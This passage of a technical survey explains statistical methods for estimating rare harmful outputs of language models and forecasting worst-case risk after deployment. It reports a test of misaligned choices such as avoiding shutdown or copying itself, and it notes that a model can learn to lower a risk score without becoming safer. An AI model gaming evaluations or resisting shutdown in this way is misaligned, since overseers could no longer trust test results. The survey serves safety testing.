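Splitting methods divide a rare failure into a series of more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual approach, which sets rising thresholds on a score. The probability of passing the last threshold is the product of the probabilities of passing each threshold, given that all earlier ones were passed. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can become four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each.

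Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long response. Their prompts were strings of 40 tokens, which a fixed procedure generated from random numbers. The method works as follows:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each response.
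2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accept a new prompt only if its response also passes the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts in the new set, counting repeats when a change is rejected.
4. Repeat the selection with a higher threshold until at least a tenth of the set reaches the target length.

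For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. The estimated rate was 3.35 in 10,000, which means that about 335 prompts in the last set reached the target:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling with the same number of responses would have found one or two failures. If all the prompts in each set were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the rate, compared with about 90% for direct sampling. The real error is probably larger than 17%, because each later set descends from only 100 prompts, and many of the prompts in it are similar.

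Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In every case, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about the method's accuracy at much lower rates.

Their method needs only the model's responses, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model. But the estimated rates apply to the artificial prompts, not to ordinary use. Changing the small language model that helps generate the prompts changed some results more than 50-fold. For Sonnet, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

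Splitting also needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer. Response length is such a score, but a grader that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" gives no intermediate thresholds. Even with a graded score, splitting can miss a kind of failure. If some prompts lead gradually to very long responses and others trigger them suddenly, the first 1,000 prompts may contain only the gradual kind. Small changes to those prompts may never produce the sudden kind, and the estimate will then be too low.

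### Splitting within an answer

Sequential Monte Carlo can apply the same idea while a model is writing. The sampler develops many partial answers at once, copies the promising ones, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to compensate.

A simplified version of the method that Liu and colleagues propose might start with 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few words, 990 have begun to refuse and 10 have begun to comply. The sampler then continues 500 copies drawn from each group. The complying group still has a total weight of 1%, so each of its 500 copies has a weight of 1/50,000. If five of them end in harm and none of the refusals does, the estimated failure rate is 5/50,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, directly sampling 1,000 answers would find a failure only about 10% of the time.

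This method always draws the next words from the original model, so every kind of failure remains possible. For the toxic stories, the best version worked as well as direct sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. It grouped the early partial answers by the model's internal activations, which contain some information about how an answer will end, and the later ones by a toxicity score.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo guides each step with a prediction of how the answer will end. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls these predictions twist functions. A good one favours partial answers that look harmless now but are likely to become harmful. *Foresight* (2026), which covers random systems in general, explains that the estimate is unbiased even if the learned predictions are poor.

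An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in most tests, as in the example with harmful stories. When Liu and colleagues grouped partial answers at random, their method was unbiased, but about 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

### Adding up harmful branches

A model's refusal shows only that one possible answer is safe, as *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out. Nazeri and colleagues search the other answers by treating all possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds a token. If a model starts with "Sure" 1% of the time, follows it with "here" 10% of the time, and then gives a banned word 10% of the time, that path has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

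Any answer with a harmful opening counts as harmful, so the probability of a harmful branch includes everything that could follow it. Adding the probabilities of separate harmful branches gives a lower bound on the elicitation probability. Unlike a confidence bound, this bound can't be wrong because of sampling, although it still depends on the grader. The search starts with probable partial answers whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. A poor search finds fewer harmful branches, which lowers the bound but does not invalidate it.

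The table gives results at temperature 1.0, with each token sampled from the model's ten most probable tokens. Each method could generate only about 1,000 tokens.

| Model and request | Direct sampling, 95% interval | Lower bound from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients for a bomb | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B, how to rob a bank | 0 to 10.2% | 1.8 in 100 million |
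| Llama-3.2-3B, software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 0 to 9.2% | 7.9 in 10 billion |
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for peaceful use | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 in 100 trillion |

The intervals from direct sampling are wide because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 to 69 responses. But even 10,000 responses without a failure would give a two-sided upper limit of 3.7 in 10,000, almost 900 times the lower bound in the first row.

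A lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a developer says that Llama-3.2-3B answers the bomb request harmfully at most once in 10 million tries at these settings, the first row shows that the claim is false. The row does not show that the rate is at most 1 in a million, because the search may have missed other harmful branches. For Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.2, the search found no harmful branches, so the lower bound is zero, which is compatible with any rate.

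To get a guaranteed upper bound the same way, a tester would have to show that nearly all the probability belongs to harmless answers. This is much harder because an answer that starts harmlessly can still become harmful, so the tester has to follow each one to its end. Suppose answers are 128 tokens long and no token has a probability above 90%. Each answer then has a probability of at most 1.4 in a million, so showing that the elicitation probability is below 1 in 10,000 would mean checking at least 700,000 complete answers, and usually far more.

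### When weighted samples give an upper bound

For an upper confidence bound, the tester needs a limit on the weight of every possible failure, including those the test never produced. They multiply the Clopper-Pearson bound from the altered samples by this limit to get a bound for the original model, just as the cap W converts a test bound into a deployment bound. In the first example, every failure had a weight of 1/1,000 and 100 of 1,000 responses were harmful. The 95% upper bound on the altered rate is about 11.7%, so the bound for the original model is about 1.2 in 10,000.

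That calculation is valid only if the tester knows that all failures have such low weights. The largest weight in the sample does not establish this. For example, with the third sampler in the earlier table, a typical test contains only failures with a weight of 1/5,000, while the unseen stories have a weight of 10.

Drawing half of the responses from the original model and half from the altered one guarantees that no weight exceeds 2. But if 10,000 such responses contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2 × 3/10,000, or 6 in 10,000. The 5,000 original responses would give the same bound on their own, so the altered responses do not lower it.

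Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token, which gives a much weaker limit on the weight. With equal shares, each token can double the weight, so a 100-token answer could have a weight of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. If the original model takes over after ten tokens, the limit is 2^10, or 1,024. In both cases the sampler can produce every answer the original model can, but the limit is too high for a useful upper bound from a few hundred samples.

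Testers can also leave the model unchanged and choose prompts that are more likely to cause failures. They then know the weights, provided they know how common each kind of prompt is in the original distribution. DNV describes work on cars and drones that likewise uses capped weights to get a bound.

Suppose 1% of prompts concern dangerous chemicals, and a tester draws 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest. If the model fails on 50 of the chemical prompts and none of the others, the estimated overall failure rate is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that estimate. If the tester instead drew 10,000 prompts at random from the full set, they would expect one failure.

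The upper bound, however, is higher than the 4.7 in 10,000 from a direct test with one failure. If each group gets half of the 5% error allowance, the chemical prompts contribute at most 1.3 in 10,000 to the overall rate and the other prompts at most 7.3 in 10,000, for a total of 8.6 in 10,000. Concentrating on suspicious prompts measures the failure rate more precisely where failures are expected, but leaves fewer trials for ruling out failures elsewhere.

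Most of the methods in this table give only an estimate.

| Method | What it gives | Upper confidence bound | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Estimate | Yes, if the trials are independent | Responses |
| Choosing failure-prone prompts | Estimate | Yes, if the weights have a known limit | Responses, and the share of each kind of prompt |
| Importance sampling over random inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Estimate | Only with a known limit on the weights | Model weights |
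| Importance sampling with an altered model (Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Estimate | Only with a known limit on the weights | Model weights |
| Extending a trend from blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Estimate | No | Next-token scores from the model and a less safe version |
| Splitting over prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Estimate | No | Responses, and a graded score |
| Splitting within an answer (Liu and colleagues) | Estimate | Approximate, for very large samples | Partial answers, and internal activations in the best version |
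| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Estimate | No, unless the tester can limit the error separately | Next-token probabilities, and a trained guide |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Certain lower bound for one prompt | No | Next-token probabilities and internal activations |

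## Forecasting failures that testing has not shown

Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it is harmful. They then use the riskiest test prompts to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among the far larger number that users send after release.

### From ten prompts to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
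2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in 10,000 gives −2.22, 1 in 1,000 gives −1.93, and one half gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all prompts that would score higher than each. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, log S = aψ + b.
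5. To make a forecast for n prompts, find the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The conversion to scores keeps every forecast below 100%, however far the line extends. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S falls in a straight line at high scores. They reason by analogy that picking the riskiest of more and more prompts is a little like training a model for longer, and a model's prediction error tends to fall as a power of the training effort. They offer this only as intuition, so the case for the line depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

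Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 prompts implies that 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability above 10^−4 (1 in 10,000), and 0.1% have one above 10^−3 (1 in 1,000). On such a line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here that proportion is a quarter, so the exponent goes from 4 to 3 and then to 2.25. The table also shows the forecasts for slightly different slopes.

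| Number of prompts | Exponent shrinks by 20% | By 25% | By 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 1 million | 2.9% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 29% | 44% |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk in deployment:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. In the example, it is about 2.1% for 100,000 prompts.
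- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives about 1 in 6.6 million.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If all prompts followed the line, the average failure rate would be about 7.7 in a million, and the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts would be about 54%.

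In this example, at least one failure is more likely than not, even though the worst prompt would fail only about one time in 50.

### How the forecasts did

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues then used the target model's token probabilities to calculate, without sampling, how likely it was to answer each prompt with one specific harmful sentence. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

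The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts, not just the riskiest ones. This log-normal method underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

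| Measure | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The straight line did better on all three measures, but some of its errors were very large. If the 72% and the average factor of 47 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average factor of more than 2,000. Larger tests reduced the average error for worst-query risk from a factor of about 105 with 100 prompts to about 22 with 1,000.

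A fixed sentence doesn't cover other wordings of the same instructions, and Angell and colleagues describe the reliance on handcrafted answers as a limitation. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, sampling 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 answers per prompt where failures were very rare. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. For up to 10,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for the simple assumption that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt.

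The absolute error is less clear, since it is 17 percentage points in the main text and 12 in the appendix. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases, so a developer relying on it would have missed the other 25%.

These results come from prompts that fail fairly often. With 100 answers per prompt, the lowest nonzero failure rate a tester can observe is 1%, and a prompt with no observed failures has no usable score. In the worked example, even the riskiest test prompts fail only about once in 1,000 answers, so the tester would need thousands of answers to each. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating these low probabilities with importance sampling, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes its own estimates of them.

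Jones and colleagues also tested prompts that were not attacks. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no tested system prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, but their method's advantage there was much smaller. When they averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

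Angell and colleagues predict the worst prompt in a new set without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

In one experiment, Grok-3 rewordings of harmful requests were randomly divided into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and the predictions matched the results well. But with 25 wordings of each request, almost every request must have had wordings in both sets. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method works on new requests. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest tested value, however many prompts users send.

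### Why the forecast has no confidence guarantee

Wilks's method, the one behind the 59 reactor simulations, also applies to a test of 1,000 prompts. If the tester drew the prompts at random and measured each elicitation probability exactly, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all prompts have a higher probability than the highest one in the test. This is the 3/n bound applied to prompts instead of responses. The prompts above that maximum could produce a failure every time, so the method cannot guarantee an average failure rate below 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 responses. The line in the worked example implies fewer than one failure in 100,000 responses, but that figure depends on the assumption that the line continues.

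In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, using real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. Their forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

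Part of the error is due to chance, because the line depends on a few high scores. The usual way of assigning shares to those scores also makes the line slightly too steep on average, which tends to make forecasts too high. This may be one reason Jones and colleagues overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it.

The tail may also curve. The forecast would be too high if a safeguard kept every elicitation probability below 1%, because the line would continue past 1%. It would be too low if the risk rose faster than the line at high scores. In a second WildChat experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for offensive openings were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so a developer can't assume that the forecast will overestimate the risk.

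The most dangerous case is a rare kind of prompt that the test misses. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 belongs to a kind that always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no prompts of this kind, while 100,000 deployment prompts would include about ten. The line would still give a worst-query risk of 2.1%, although the true figure would be 100%. No analysis of the other prompts can correct this error if they have nothing in common with the missing kind.

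Schwarzer and Niekum explain that if high-scoring prompts are at most W times as common in deployment as in the test, a developer can account for the difference by making the forecast for W times as many prompts. With W at 10, the forecast for 100,000 prompts in the example rises from 2.1% to 5.4%. The adjusted forecast is still not a confidence bound. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be very similar by common statistical measures and still differ greatly in their highest scores. For example, a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 50,000 deployment prompts hardly affects overall similarity, but would probably appear among 100,000 prompts.

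Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem. The chemical and biological experiment generated prompts with a fixed procedure that did not adjust to the target's answers. An adaptive attacker may soon reach prompts that this procedure would almost never have produced, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to how far to extrapolate along the line.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line more closely. Retraining a model that had to keep a password secret reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A milder form of training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer answers from a larger version of the model. It revealed the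 password in 388 of them before retraining and in none afterwards. All the models they retrained had at most 8 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing on the largest models.

### Failure types that nobody has listed

These forecasts concern a failure that the tester has already defined, but a model may also fail in ways that nobody listed. The Good-Turing estimate uses the types of failure that a test has found to predict how often other types will occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it as the share of observations whose type occurred exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

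Suppose reviewers read 10,000 responses, find 60 failures and sort them into ten types, with 25, 14, 8, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 cases. Four types occurred once, so an estimated 4 in 10,000 future responses (0.04%), or about 400,000 in a billion, should contain a type of failure that the test did not find.

This works because each response can be treated as if it came after the other 9,999. Four of the 10,000 responses contain a failure type that appears in none of the others. *Forking* (2026) states that, averaged over repeated tests, the share of n observations whose type occurred only once exactly equals the total probability of the types still unseen after n − 1 observations.

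The result is an estimate with only a weak general guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a 2003 bound by McAllester and Ortiz that applies to any distribution of types. For 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of about 5 percentage points, more than 100 times the estimate. Reducing the possible error to 0.03 percentage points would take about 285 million responses.

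The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the failures, ranging from zero if they put all 60 in one type to 0.6% if they treat each as a different type. A test with no failures also gives an estimate of zero. The 3/n bound is more useful then, because it covers all types of failure together, including those nobody listed, provided the grader recognises them as failures.

A tester can also count all unlisted failure types as a single type. The tester uses the first 10,000 responses to fix the list of known types, then counts only failures of other types in the next 10,000. If there are none, the 95% upper bound on the combined rate of all unlisted types is 0.03%. If there are three, the bound is about 0.078%. This works even when known failures are common, as long as the model stays the same and the tester sets the rule for sorting failures before the second batch.

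*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the same probability that stays valid at every point during testing, so the tester does not have to fix the number of trials in advance. In the paper's experiments, the bound held in more than 95% of repetitions. Two bounds based on Good-Turing held every time, which suggests that they were higher than necessary. The method also allows several failures in one session and can use software to decide whether a failure is new by comparing its description with those of earlier failures.

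The same reasoning applies to the share of deployment traffic that a test does not cover. If 120 of 10,000 randomly drawn user prompts are each the only one on their topic, about 1.2% of new prompts will be on topics that do not appear in the sample. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that appear in a sample but too rarely to support a reliable judgement.

The total rate of unseen failure types does not show how common any one of them is. The 0.04% in the example could be one type that occurs 4 times in 10,000 responses, or 400 types that each occur once in a million. A little more testing would probably let a developer find and fix the single common type, but most of the 400 would remain hidden.

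Colombi and colleagues therefore bound the highest rate among the failure types that testing has not shown. A simple version works if each response can contain only one type of failure. At most 1,000 types can then have a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more, because the rates cannot add up to more than 100%. Each of these types has at most a 0.0045% chance of never appearing in 10,000 responses, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most 4.5%. With 95% confidence, every unseen type therefore has a rate below 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000. For a single type that the tester named in advance, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. The first bound is higher because it also covers types that nobody had named.

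Colombi and colleagues allow one response to contain any number of types. If the number of possible types is known, the earlier correction for several kinds of harm still works. For 10,000 responses, the bound is 9.9 in 10,000 with 1,000 possible types and 16.8 in 10,000 with a million. If the number of possible types is unlimited, they prove that a bound based only on the number of responses cannot be useful. They instead give a bound that uses the observed counts and requires a mild assumption limiting the sum of the rates.

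They also use these bounds to decide when to stop testing. A developer who wants to find every type with a rate above 1 in 1,000 can keep testing until the bound falls below that figure. In their simulations, this rule remained reliable when they added false rare types to the data, while rules based on the total unseen probability could stop too early or require much more sampling. An automatic grader could create similar false types by giving new names to old failures.

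None of these calculations covers failures that the grader misses. If reviewers mistook 50 deceptive responses for ordinary answers, the Good-Turing estimate would still be 0.04%.
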